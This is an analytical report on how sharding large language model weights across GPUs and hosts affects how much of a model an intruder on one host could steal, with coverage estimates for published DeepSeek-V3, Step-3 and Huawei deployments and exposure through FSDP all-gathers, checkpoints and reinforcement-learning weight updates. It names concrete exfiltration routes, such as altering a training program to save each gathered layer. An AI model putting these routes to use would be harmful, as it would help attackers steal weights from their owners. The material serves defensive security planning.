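# Does splitting a model's weights across many machines limit what one compromised host can steal?

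## How a large model is split across machines, and what a thief needs

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until they contain what the model has learned. The biggest models don't fit in a single processor's memory, so the companies that train and run them split the weights into pieces, called shards, and spread them over several processors, often on several machines. An intruder on one of those machines may find only part of the model there.

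Weights attract thieves because stealing them avoids the cost of training a model. In a study of protecting weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the plan software follows to arrange the weights into layers. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is small, many engineers have to know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

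In a sharded service, every machine probably has the model's architecture. *Parallelism and Scaling*, a manual page for vLLM, an open-source program that serves models, tells operators to give each machine an identical software environment, including the same model path. An intruder on one machine still lacks the rest of the weights.

### From parameters to bytes

A model's size is its number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. A parameter takes up four bytes in 32-bit precision, two in 16-bit precision, and one in the 8-bit format FP8. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) published an unusually detailed account of its model DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They take up 671 gigabytes (GB) at one byte each and 1.34 terabytes (TB) at two bytes each.

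These processors are mostly GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics. A server with eight GPUs of 80 GB each has 640 GB of GPU memory, so it cannot hold even the one-byte version, and a working service also needs memory for the conversations in progress. RAND assumed that the weights of the most advanced models run to terabytes, and considered this size an advantage for the defender because it makes copying easier to notice.

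Training a model takes several times more memory than running it. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) needed 12 bytes per parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 140 GB per GPU for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, or 16 bytes per parameter. Most of that memory holds data used only for training, so a thief who just wants to run the model doesn't need to steal it.

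### Four layers on four GPUs

This example splits a toy model of four layers, each with one billion weights, across four GPUs. One modern GPU could easily hold the whole model, but small numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow. The input passes through the layers in order, and each layer multiplies it by large matrices of weights.

Tensor parallelism cuts every matrix into slices and gives each GPU one slice of each. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, found a cut that needs little communication. Part of a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix B. They cut A by columns and B by rows, which for four GPUs gives:

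GeLU(XA)B = GeLU(XA₁)B₁ + GeLU(XA₂)B₂ + GeLU(XA₃)B₃ + GeLU(XA₄)B₄

GPU 1 needs only A₁ and B₁, GPU 2 only A₂ and B₂, and so on, and the GPUs add up their results at the end. Cutting A by rows would require the GPUs to exchange results an extra time, halfway through, because the GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs. No GPU has a complete layer, but each has a full copy of the layer-normalisation parameters, which are a very small part of the model. Shoeybi and colleagues found it more efficient to duplicate these parameters than to send results between GPUs.

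Pipeline parallelism splits a model between layers. Each GPU or host holds one or more complete, consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its activations (the intermediate values computed from the input) to the next. Huang and colleagues combined this method with a technique that recomputes some values to save memory, and scaled a model from 282 million parameters on one processor to 83.9 billion on 128.

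Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. A layer in such a model contains several sub-networks, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) spread the experts over the devices and copied all the other layers to every device. Suppose each layer of the toy model has four experts of 200 million weights each and another 200 million weights that every token uses. Each of four GPUs then holds one expert from every layer plus all the common weights, for a total of 1.6 billion weights, or 40% of the model.

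Real mixture-of-experts models have a much smaller common part. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them for each token. Nearly all its layers have 256 routed experts each, and a token uses eight of them, or 1/32. If R is the number of parameters in routed experts and N is the number of all other parameters, both in billions, then R + N = 671 and R/32 + N = 37, so R is about 654 and N is about 17. If an operator copied everything except the routed experts to every GPU, each copy would be about 2.5% of the model.

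Data parallelism gives every GPU, or every group of GPUs, a full copy of the model and a different share of the work. It adds speed but saves no memory, so *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, calls it usually insufficient on its own for recent sparse mixture-of-experts models.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) is a training method in which each GPU stores only a slice of the weights but computes with complete layers. *PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes how each GPU collects the missing slices of a layer or small group of layers from its peers just before it needs them, computes, and then frees the memory.

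| Method | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | Share of the model on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | First quarter of every matrix in layers 1 to 4 | Second quarter of every matrix in layers 1 to 4 | 25%, plus small duplicates |
| Pipeline parallelism | All of layer 1 | All of layer 2 | 25% |
| Expert parallelism | Expert 1 of every layer, plus all common weights | Expert 2 of every layer, plus all common weights | 40% |
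| Data parallelism | Whole model | Whole model | 100% |
| FSDP | One quarter of each layer in storage | Another quarter of each layer in storage | 25% in storage; whole layers pass through in turn |

### Why the host is the unit that matters

A host, also called a node, is one server running one operating system, usually with four or eight GPUs, so a break-in rarely exposes only one GPU. A replica is one complete set of shards that can serve the model on its own. A cluster is the whole pool of connected hosts, and it may run many replicas. DeepSeek's training cluster had 2,048 GPUs at eight to a host, or 256 hosts.

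It makes sense to count by host because all the GPUs in a host normally run under one operating system. So do the programs that load weights into the GPUs and the driver those programs use to reach GPU memory. An intruder with administrator rights can read the programs' memory or replace them with versions that write the weights to disk. In an ordinary installation, someone who takes over the machine through one GPU can therefore also reach the weights on the others. However, an intruder may be confined to a virtual machine with only some of the GPUs, and some hardware can encrypt memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. Without such a barrier, it is safer to assume that whoever controls the host can reach everything on it.

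Counting the share of the model on each GPU can greatly understate how much a thief could take from one host. According to vLLM's manual, a model too large for one host is commonly split using tensor parallelism across the GPUs inside each host and pipeline parallelism across hosts. *Charon* (2026), a paper on simulating such systems, uses the same arrangement as its example. With two hosts of eight GPUs each, every GPU holds a sixteenth of the model, in slices of layers, but every host holds half of the model in complete layers, because all eight slices of each layer are on the same host.

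### Coverage

Some measure of the haul is necessary, and the number of machines will not do. Coverage is the share of a model's distinct parameters that an attacker has obtained:

coverage = distinct parameters obtained ÷ distinct parameters in the model

Coverage counts only distinct weights because clusters store many duplicates. In the expert-parallel toy model, GPUs 1 and 2 together hold 3.2 billion weights counting duplicates, but 800 million are stored on both. An attacker with both GPUs has 2.4 billion distinct weights out of 4 billion, a coverage of 60%.

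Replicas widen the gap further. Shoeybi and colleagues trained their 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs by splitting it across eight GPUs and running 64 copies in parallel. Stealing the weights from all eight GPUs of one copy would give a thief the whole model, but a thief who stole from one GPU in each copy could get the same eighth 64 times.

The share of the weights a thief steals doesn't measure how useful they are. Half the weights may be much less than half as useful as the full model, but they may still have some value to a thief who can rebuild the rest.

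### Three attackers

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. How well sharding protects the weights depends more on how many hosts an attacker can reach and whether the attacker can choose them.

An attacker who gains a single host by chance, for instance by scanning the internet for servers with an unpatched flaw, takes whatever shard is on it. Splitting looks most effective in this case, but the attacker may break into other hosts later. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) studies a network in which volunteers lend machines to train a model together and the system assigns them to pipeline stages at random. A dishonest volunteer needs a place in every stage to collect the whole model, and can gather the stages one after another by leaving and rejoining under new names. Commercial clusters do not admit volunteers, but an intruder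 who keeps finding new ways in is in a similar position.

A more capable attacker chooses which hosts to break into. Configuration files and the names of running jobs can reveal which machine holds which shard, so the attacker can target machines that together hold a full copy of the weights and skip duplicates. If a replica occupies four hosts, four successful break-ins are enough, even in a cluster of hundreds of machines.

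The most dangerous attacker controls the whole cluster, using the credentials of an administrator or of the software that starts jobs on every host. Splitting the weights does little to stop this attacker, because an operator must be able to place a shard on each host and start the model, and a thief with the same powers can usually retrieve the shards.

### The question, and who has to prove what

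Suppose an attacker fully controls one host in a system that splits each replica of the model across several hosts. What share of the weights does the attacker get, and how much extra work does it take to get the rest, compared with breaking into a host that holds the entire model? A useful answer has to specify the type of attacker, because a layout that hinders an intruder who got into one host by luck may barely slow a malicious administrator.

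Anyone who claims that splitting a model has a security benefit needs to show it, because models are split for other reasons. Shoeybi and colleagues did it because of the memory limits of processors, and Huang and colleagues did it for memory and speed. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) says that when a model is serving users, the only advantage pipeline parallelism still has over plain data parallelism is that the weights fit into memory. None of these reasons requires an operator to keep the shards apart once memory is no longer a constraint.

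Many models no longer need to be split across machines. The current DGX B300 server has eight GPUs with 288 GB each, for a total of 2.3 TB according to NVIDIA's documentation, although its product page lists 2.1 TB. Either is enough to hold all of DeepSeek-V3, even at two bytes per parameter. An operator who moves the model from older hardware to one such server improves the service but leaves all the weights protected by a single operating system. The operator may well not notice that this changes security, because nobody had recorded the split as a safeguard.

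What an intruder can steal from one host depends on what the host stores, what passes through it, and whether the intruder can use it to compromise other hosts. A host may have access to the full model even if its GPUs hold only part of it, since vLLM's manual recommends downloading the model to every host in advance or keeping it on storage that all of them can read. An intruder who finds a complete copy there doesn't need the shards in GPU memory. Under pipeline parallelism, a host receives activations from other hosts, while under FSDP it receives their weights. The vLLM manual also warns that traffic between hosts is unencrypted and that anyone who gets onto that network could exploit the message format to run their own code.

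## How much of the model one host holds in published deployments

A few operators have described how they divide a model between hosts in enough detail to calculate what share of the weights each host holds. Most of these descriptions concern DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture and number of parameters (671 billion). The calculations below include only the weights in the memory of a host's GPUs or similar processors and exclude any copy on its disks.

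### Counting the parameters of DeepSeek-V3

Working backwards from the number of parameters each token uses gave about 654 billion parameters in routed experts and 17 billion elsewhere. Counting the experts gives the same answer. DeepSeek built the model with 61 layers, and all but the first three have 256 routed experts each. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, while each expert works internally with a list of 2,048. An expert consists of three matrices that convert between the two sizes, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models*, explain. The sum is then:

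3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 44.04 million parameters in one expert

44.04 million × 256 experts × 58 layers ≈ 653.9 billion parameters in routed experts

671 billion − 653.9 billion ≈ 17.1 billion other parameters

The other parameters include the attention weights, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, and one shared expert per expert layer, which every token passes through. Each token also uses eight routed experts in each of the 58 expert layers, about 20.4 billion parameters in total. The nearly 17 billion active parameters outside the routed experts are 2.5% of the model but nearly half of the 37 billion parameters that any token uses.

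This small common part matters because operators tend to copy it to every host and split only the routed experts. If a host holds all of the common part and k different routed experts from each layer, then:

coverage from one host = (17.1 + 653.9 × k/256) ÷ 671

Coverage can't fall below 2.5% under this arrangement, however many hosts share the experts. Each additional expert per layer adds about 0.4%.

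Yang and colleagues explain that a model's experts are well suited to being split across hosts because each token's data goes only to the GPUs that hold the experts chosen for it. Tensor parallelism needs more traffic between GPUs, so it works better inside a host, where the links are about three times as fast as those between hosts.

### DeepSeek's own service

DeepSeek's service processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). These stages use the hardware differently, so DeepSeek runs them on separate groups of hosts, and each group holds a complete copy of the model.

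A DeepSeek prefill group has four hosts, each with eight 80 GB NVIDIA H800 GPUs. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), each GPU holds nine routed experts per layer, plus its own copy of the shared expert and the attention weights. The 32 GPUs therefore have 288 slots per layer for 256 routed experts. DeepSeek uses the 32 spare slots, one on each GPU, for second copies of busy experts, so that no GPU falls far behind the others.

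One host therefore has 72 expert slots per layer, of which eight are spare. If the spare slots only duplicate experts that the host already has, k is 64 and the host holds 26.9% of the model. If they all contain experts from other hosts, k is 72 and the share rises to 30.0%. At one byte per parameter, an intruder would find 181 to 201 GB of distinct weights. The eight GPUs store about 320 GB of weights in total, but much of that is eight copies of the same 17 billion parameters.

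DeepSeek published an overview of its serving system around the start of March 2025 (Mishra, 2025, *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*). In the layout that Zuo and colleagues describe, the decode group is larger, with 18 hosts. Each of their 144 GPUs holds two routed experts per layer, which again makes 288 slots. Each host has 16 of these slots, so it holds at most 8.6% of the model, or about 58 GB at one byte per parameter. The figure is slightly lower if two of the 16 slots contain the same expert.

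DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 describes an even wider decode group of 40 hosts and 320 GPUs. Each GPU holds one expert per layer, and 64 of the GPUs hold either the shared expert or a spare copy of a routed one. Many hosts lack the shared expert, so this deployment is an exception to the rule that every host holds the whole common part. The shared expert is the same size as a routed one, so a host can hold at most eight experts per layer plus the rest of the common part, or 5.2% of the model. By March 2025, the group had shrunk to 18 hosts, and the most that one host could hold had risen to nearly 9%.

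Prefill and decode hosts serve the same model, but a prefill host yields about three times as much of it, so an attacker who can reach both has no reason to target a decode host. Breaking into four prefill hosts is enough to steal the complete weights, so the 18-way split of the decode group offers no protection against that attacker.

A host also holds a larger share of the parameters used for a typical token than its coverage suggests. If tokens went to all experts equally often, a prefill host would hold about 60% of the parameters that an average token uses, and a decode host about 48%. Most of those parameters belong to the common part, which is identical on every host, so an attacker who breaks into a second host gains much less.

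### The same model on other systems

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, reproduced DeepSeek's approach on 12 rented hosts with eight H100 GPUs each. An unsigned set of notes in Chinese, *大规模 EP 部署实测*, lists four hosts for prefill and nine for decode. That adds up to 13 hosts, not 12, so the split is doubtful. If nine hosts did share the experts, each GPU would need about four slots per layer and one host could hold up to 15% of the model.

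Huawei's layout puts much more of the model on one host. Its CloudMatrix384 system has 48 hosts, each with eight Huawei AI processors, called NPUs. Each NPU contains two chips that the serving software treats as separate devices, so a host has 16 devices. Zuo and colleagues run prefill for DeepSeek-R1 on 16 NPUs, which would fill two hosts. Each chip holds eight routed experts per layer and a spare copy of one expert, so a host has between 128 and 144 different experts out of 256. It holds roughly 50 to 57% of the model, depending on which experts the spares duplicate and how the hosts divide the attention weights. For decoding, the same system typically uses 160 NPUs, or 20 hosts, and one host holds at most about 8%.

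| Deployment of DeepSeek-V3 or R1 | Hosts per copy of the model | Different routed experts per layer on one host | Share of the model on one host |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, prefill | 4 | 64–72 | 27–30% |
| DeepSeek, decode, December 2024 | 40 | Up to 8 | Up to 5% |
| DeepSeek, decode, March 2025 | 18 | Up to 16 | Up to 9% |
| SGLang on H100 GPUs, decode (doubtful split) | 9 | Up to 32 | Up to 15% |
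| Huawei CloudMatrix384, prefill | 2 | 128–144 | About 50–57% |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384, decode | 20 | Up to 16 | Up to 8% |
| One server with eight H200 GPUs | 1 | 256 | 100% |

The percentages apply to a single moment. vLLM includes a load balancer that reassigns experts to GPUs and moves their weights while the model is running, so a host may hold different experts an hour later. Spare copies of experts also remain in use. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) presents a method for choosing which copy should process a token. Counting expert slots without checking for duplicates will therefore overstate coverage.

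Putting attention and the expert layers on separate machines could give hosts very unequal shares of the model. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes how the Chinese company StepFun serves its model Step-3 with attention on one set of GPUs and the expert layers on another. StepFun puts the matrix multiplications around attention at 20.7 billion operations per token. Each weight accounts for two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so attention has about 10.3 billion weights, or 3% of the 316 billion in the language part of the model.

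One Step-3 decoding group uses 32 GPUs, which would fill four eight-GPU hosts. Suppose each host runs either attention or experts, and the expert hosts split their weights evenly, without duplicates. If attention took up one host, the other three would each hold about 32% of the model. If it took up two, the other two would each hold about 48%, so an intruder might get 3% of the model from an attention host or nearly half from an expert host.

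Step-3's host count also has little to do with memory. Its weights take about 316 GB at one byte each, so they would fit on a single server with 640 GB of GPU memory. StepFun uses several servers because of speed and cost. It also argues that groups of 32 GPUs are more reliable than groups of 320 and less prone to network congestion. Reliability and congestion are good engineering reasons to use fewer hosts, each of which then holds more of the model.

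### When one host holds everything

Yang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 on a single server with eight H200 GPUs, in experiments on speeding up the model by using fewer experts. Each GPU has 141 GB of memory, for a total of 1,128 GB. The model takes up 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter, which leaves about 457 GB for conversations in progress and other working data. Whoever controlled that server would have had the entire model. The server also had about 2 TB of ordinary memory, enough for a complete copy even at 16 bits.

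Many smaller operators may keep a full copy of the model on a single host. Zuo and colleagues say that slow links between hosts lead many operators to keep their tensor-parallel and expert-parallel groups inside one host. If such an operator doesn't also divide the layers between hosts, each host that runs the model holds all of its weights.

Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and some loss of accuracy, makes it easier to fit a whole model on one host. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the memory a model takes up. NVIDIA has published a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 that needs fewer of its Blackwell GPUs than the 8-bit original, according to vLLM's guide *DeepSeek R1*. At 4 bits, the weights take up about 336 GB, plus a little for the scaling factors that quantization requires. Each of the four H800 hosts in DeepSeek's prefill group has enough memory to hold a complete copy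 of this version.

A one-trillion-parameter model, about the size of some of the largest openly released ones, takes up 1,000 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 500 GB at 4 bits. One DGX B300, with eight 288 GB GPUs, has enough memory for two complete 8-bit copies or four 4-bit copies.

| Weights | Size | Eight 80 GB GPUs (640 GB) | Eight 141 GB GPUs (1,128 GB) | Eight 288 GB GPUs (2,304 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
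| 671 billion at 8 bits | 671 GB | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| 671 billion at 4 bits | 336 GB | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 1 trillion at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | Does not fit | Fits, with 128 GB left | Fits |
| 1 trillion at 4 bits | 500 GB | Fits, with 140 GB left | Fits | Fits |
| 2 trillion at 8 bits | 2,000 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits, with 304 GB left |
| 2 trillion at 4 bits | 1,000 GB | Does not fit | Fits, with 128 GB left | Fits |

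The two-trillion-parameter rows are realistic, since Zuo and colleagues cite nearly two trillion parameters for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. At 8 bits per parameter, a model of that size would just fit on one current server, with little memory left for serving users. At 4 bits it would fit comfortably. Memory alone would force an operator to split a model only if it were considerably larger or stored at a higher precision.

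For a busy service, however, cost favors spreading a model over many hosts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) argues that it takes several hosts to serve large mixture-of-experts models effectively. When more requests share a set of experts, each expert does more work every time a GPU reads its weights from memory. SGLang's 12-host deployment produced 22,300 output tokens per second per host, while Yang and colleagues measured about 2,750 tokens per second on their single server with 128 simultaneous requests. The comparison is rough, because the loads and GPUs differed and Yang and colleagues weren't trying to fill the server to capacity. Still, a gap this large suggests why a company with millions of users might keep spreading a model over many hosts even after buying servers that could each hold the whole model.

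Single-host and multi-host deployments will probably coexist, sometimes in the same company. A company might run an internal test deployment on one server while its public service uses twenty. An attacker could then steal the whole model by compromising only the test server. Each added single-host copy also raises the chance that an intruder who reaches a machine at random will find all the weights there.

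### Racks with many small hosts

Rack-scale systems connect dozens of processors so closely that software can treat them almost as one large machine. NVIDIA promotes its GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, for expert parallelism across many GPUs. The rack counts as one host only if a single break-in gives the attacker control of all of it. If each group of four GPUs runs under its own operating system, the rack has 18 hosts.

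If an operator spreads DeepSeek-V3 over all 72 GPUs in the rack, with the same 288 expert slots per layer that DeepSeek uses, each GPU has four slots and each four-GPU host has 16. One host then holds at most 8.6% of the model, the same maximum as in DeepSeek's 18-host decode group, even though the rack has half as many GPUs. With eight GPUs to a host, the same rack would have nine hosts, and each could hold up to 15%. Halving the number of GPUs per host therefore nearly halves the share of the model that an attacker could steal from one host. The reduction is less than half because every host still holds the common part.

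Small hosts limit what an attacker can steal from one of them only if the operator spreads a single copy of the model across the whole rack. A host with four 288 GB GPUs has 1,152 GB of GPU memory, enough to hold all of DeepSeek-V3, or a trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits. A rack of 18 such hosts could contain 18 complete copies. Counting racks or GPUs would not distinguish this arrangement from one in which each host holds less than a tenth of the model.

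Rack-scale hardware may also weaken the boundary between hosts. Huawei designed CloudMatrix384 so that processors can reach pooled memory across the whole system, and its serving software lets an NPU write directly into the memory of NPUs on other hosts. The system also keeps blocks of model weights in a shared pool of ordinary memory so they load faster. In such a design, the 50 to 57% on a prefill host counts only the weights its own processors hold. How much more an intruder could read depends on the pool's access controls, which can't be inferred from the number of hosts.

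### What the published layouts leave open

Leading closed developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how they divide their models across hosts. They also generally do not disclose how many parameters their current models have, so outsiders can't work out one host's share from the memory of a known server. DeepSeek's figures show what one competent operator did with 80 GB GPUs in 2024 and 2025. A company with newer hardware and a different model could reasonably put each copy of the model on anything from one host to dozens.

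The published deployments also serve models whose weights anyone can download (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Step-3), so their designers had little reason to limit how much of the model one host held. A developer with secret weights might avoid putting complete copies on small servers, or separate the prefill hosts more carefully. It might also make the same choices as DeepSeek, for the same reasons of speed and cost.

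A closed developer could easily calculate how much of its model each host holds. It would need the layout of every group of hosts that runs the model, including test deployments, and a count of the distinct weights on each host. The highest count is the one to plan around, since a capable attacker will look for that host.

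## When the rest of the weights pass through a single host

Besides the weights it keeps in GPU memory, a host may receive weights from other hosts and storage systems, use them briefly, and discard them. An intruder who controls the host can save these weights as they arrive. The intruder can therefore collect the entire model, even if the host never holds more than a few percent of it at a time.

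### What each kind of traffic carries

GPUs that share a model exchange much of their data through collective operations, in which every member of a group takes part at the same time. If four GPUs each hold one block of data, an all-gather leaves every GPU with all four blocks. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that each of N devices ends up with N times the data it started with. In a reduce-scatter, each GPU starts with four blocks, the group adds up the blocks in matching positions, and each GPU keeps one of the four sums. An all-reduce leaves every GPU with all four sums, and *ZipCCL* (2026) treats it as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. In an all-to-all, each GPU sends a different block to every other GPU.

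Software can put any numbers into an operation, so the operation's name doesn't show whether it exposes weights. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes a partial result with its own slice of a matrix, and an all-reduce adds these results together. The results are activations, and the slices stay on their GPUs. Pipeline parallelism needs no collective operation between stages, since each stage sends its activations to the next. In DeepSeek-V3, the activations sent between stages come to 7,168 numbers per token, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits, while the model's weights take up 1.34 TB at that precision.

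Expert parallelism uses an all-to-all exchange twice per layer, first to send tokens to their experts and then to return the results. In *fabric-lib*, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a version of this exchange for the AI company Perplexity. The GPUs exchange token counts for each expert, send the tokens, and later combine the experts' outputs into a weighted average, all without moving the experts' weights.

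Data parallelism uses an all-reduce for gradients, the numbers that indicate how to change each parameter. There are as many gradients as weights, but a thief has little need for them here because every group of GPUs already has a full copy of the model.

Fully sharded training is different because its all-gather carries the weights. *The Big Send-off* (2025) explains that the all-gather collects parameters from all the shards to form a complete copy, while a reduce-scatter handles the gradients.

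### One fully sharded training step

Suppose eight hosts with eight GPUs each are training a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers of equal size. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB, or 1.75 GB per layer. Each of the 64 GPUs stores 1/64 of every layer, so one host stores an eighth of the model, or 17.5 GB. The GPUs work on different pieces of training text, but every piece must pass through all 80 layers, so every GPU needs all the weights at some point.

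PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), the manual page for the current version of FSDP, describes the order of events. Applied to this model, one training step goes as follows:

1. Just before layer 1 runs, the GPUs all-gather their slices of it, and each GPU then has the complete 1.75 GB layer.
2. Each GPU computes with layer 1 while the slices of layer 2 are already arriving.
3. Each GPU frees the complete copy of layer 1, keeps its own slice, and goes on to layer 2. This repeats up to layer 80.
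4. The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, runs from layer 80 to layer 1. Normally the GPUs have to gather each layer again, because they freed it during the forward pass.
5. After each layer, a reduce-scatter adds up the gradients from all the GPUs and gives each GPU the sums for its own slice.
6. Each GPU updates the slice that it stores.

The forward pass alone therefore brings every layer to every host:

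70 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 140 GB per forward pass

The host already had 17.5 GB of the weights, and it receives the other 122.5 GB from the other seven hosts. The backward pass delivers the same values again, so a thief who saved them during the forward pass gets nothing new. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (2026) notes that some configurations gather weights at four bytes each. In those configurations, the total is 280 GB per pass.

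Adding hosts reduces how much of the model each one stores, but each host still has access to all the weights. With 128 hosts, one host would store only 1.1 GB of the model and would receive the other 138.9 GB in every forward pass.

Copying the GPU memory once would yield much less than the full model, because only a layer or two is complete at any time. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* shows that standard PyTorch briefly holds two copies of the layer it is about to use, one in the order the slices arrived and one rearranged for computing. To collect all 80 layers, an intruder has to keep copying throughout a pass, for instance by changing the training program to save each layer before freeing it. The collected layers would fit easily in a large server's ordinary memory.

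*WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for moving weights on hosts that can receive 400 GB per second. At that speed, the missing 122.5 GB could arrive in about 0.3 seconds, although a real forward pass takes longer because of the computation.

An intruder on one host can't request the other hosts' slices at will, because an all-gather works only if every GPU in the group starts it together. This restriction offers little protection during training, when the group gathers every layer in every step anyway.

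### Hybrid layouts

PyTorch also has a hybrid mode, in which an attacker still needs only one host to get all the weights. The GPUs form groups that each shard a full copy of the model, and the groups exchange only gradients. If the eight hosts in the example formed two groups of four, each host would store a quarter of the model and receive the rest from the other hosts in its group. If each host were its own group, no weights would cross the network during a step, but the host's eight GPUs would together store the whole model, 17.5 GB each.

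*HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) uses a hybrid layout on Huawei hardware. The all-gathers stay within a supernode, a large group of closely connected processors, and one all-reduce per unit of the model carries gradients between supernodes. An attacker who tapped only the links between supernodes would get no weights, but controlling a host inside a supernode would still expose every layer.

One of PyTorch's memory settings can expose more of the weights to a compromised host. After the forward pass through a layer, the setting can keep that layer split into a few large slices instead of many small ones, and the manual suggests using as many slices as there are GPUs in one host. The backward pass is then faster because it gathers weights only within the host. But between the two passes, each host holds a complete copy of every layer with this setting, even though the model is nominally sharded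 across the whole cluster.

Fully sharded training exposes less of the model to each host when an operator combines it with a method that gives hosts different layers or experts. Licker and colleagues trained Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with one trillion parameters, on 256 GPUs with two pipeline stages, eight-way expert parallelism and 16-way FSDP. A host that belongs to one stage gathers layers only from that stage, so it gathers at most half the model in a training step. Its share of the experts depends on how the operator places the expert groups. It gathers half of all the experts if its eight GPUs cover all eight groups, and a sixteenth if they all belong to the same group.

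### Loading from a checkpoint

Before a host can compute with its part of a model, it has to load that part from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Amazon Web Services' *NxD Inference Weights Sharding Guide* describes two ways to do this on the company's own AI chips. An operator can split the checkpoint in advance and save one file for each processor, or the serving program can read the original checkpoint and split it every time it starts.

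For Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, splitting the weights in advance took 31 minutes, and loading the pieces then took 108 seconds. When the weights were split during loading instead, each load took 187 seconds. AWS recommends splitting during loading for weights that change often and has made it the default.

In that example, one server ran the entire model, so the choice made no difference to a thief. It matters when a model spans several hosts. If each host cuts its part from the full checkpoint while loading, it needs access to the original file, and anyone who controls the host can copy all of it. The loader might read only the part it needs, but permissions usually apply to whole files, so the host could still read the rest. Cutting the checkpoint in advance lets an operator give each host access to only its own files, although the machine that does the cutting still needs the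 full checkpoint.

Checkpoint pieces made in advance fit only one layout, and developers often change layouts. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) counted how often jobs on an AI platform loaded a checkpoint under a different layout from the one that saved it. Over six months, this happened 1,870 times when pre-training resumed, 13,080 times between training stages and 19,844 times for evaluations, or about 190 times a day altogether. In one of the paper's examples, eight saved files have to be spread over six workers. An operator who wanted to limit each worker to its own part would have to change the permissions with every new layout. It is easier to let every job read every checkpoint, and many operators probably do.

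Training jobs also leave many copies behind. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a training system that writes a checkpoint about every 250 steps, copies finished ones to Amazon's S3 storage service, and restarts a failed run from the latest valid one. Restarting requires permission to read checkpoints, but uploading new ones does not. If an operator gives every host the same credential to both read and upload checkpoints, an intruder on any host can download the model without touching GPU memory. This would take minutes, judging by LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), which puts updating a one-terabyte model through disk at several minutes.

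### Weight updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. One group of hosts, the rollout hosts, runs the model to produce attempts. Another group, the trainers, scores the attempts, adjusts the weights, and sends the new weights to the rollout hosts. A run repeats this cycle many times, and each update gives an intruder another chance to copy the weights.

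The simplest way to send an update is to broadcast all of it to every worker, which is vLLM's standard method. According to vLLM's *NCCL Engine*, each worker gets every tensor in full, "whatever its tensor-parallel shard". The weights arrive in two rotating buffers of about 1 GB each, so the full model never has to fit in a worker's memory. An intruder would have to copy each buffer before the next batch overwrote it.

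Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, point out that this is wasteful. With eight-way tensor parallelism, each worker keeps an eighth of each weight matrix and discards the rest. If several of the trainer's pipeline stages take turns to broadcast, each broadcasting GPU has to take part in every broadcast, so it also receives the other stages' weights and discards them. A trainer that computes with only one stage therefore receives the whole model during the update.

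Software developers have used broadcasts because the trainers and the rollout hosts usually split the model differently. Jiang and colleagues explain that without exact information about which weights each worker needs, the safe solution is to send all of them to every worker, and they list several popular frameworks that do so. As models have grown, broadcasts have become a bottleneck. In one production workload that Jiang and colleagues measured, GPUs spent up to 27% of the time waiting for weight transfers.

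The newer systems send each rollout host only its own part of the weights. LMSYS reduced the update time for Kimi K2 from 53 seconds to 7.2 seconds this way. Hao and colleagues cut it from 65 seconds to 3.5 for Qwen3-235B. They also updated Kimi K2 at 16 bits on 16 rollout hosts, with each copy of the model split across four hosts. The transfer moved 7.9 TB, or about 490 GB per host, which is roughly a quarter of the model. A broadcast would have sent all 2 TB to every host.

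WeightBridge applies the principle most strictly. Its planner sends each rollout host one copy of every weight it needs and no others. On 64 hosts running Kimi K2, this cut average GPU waiting time by a factor of 16.6 compared with a broadcast. An operator who adopts such a system for speed also reduces how much of the model passes through each rollout host.

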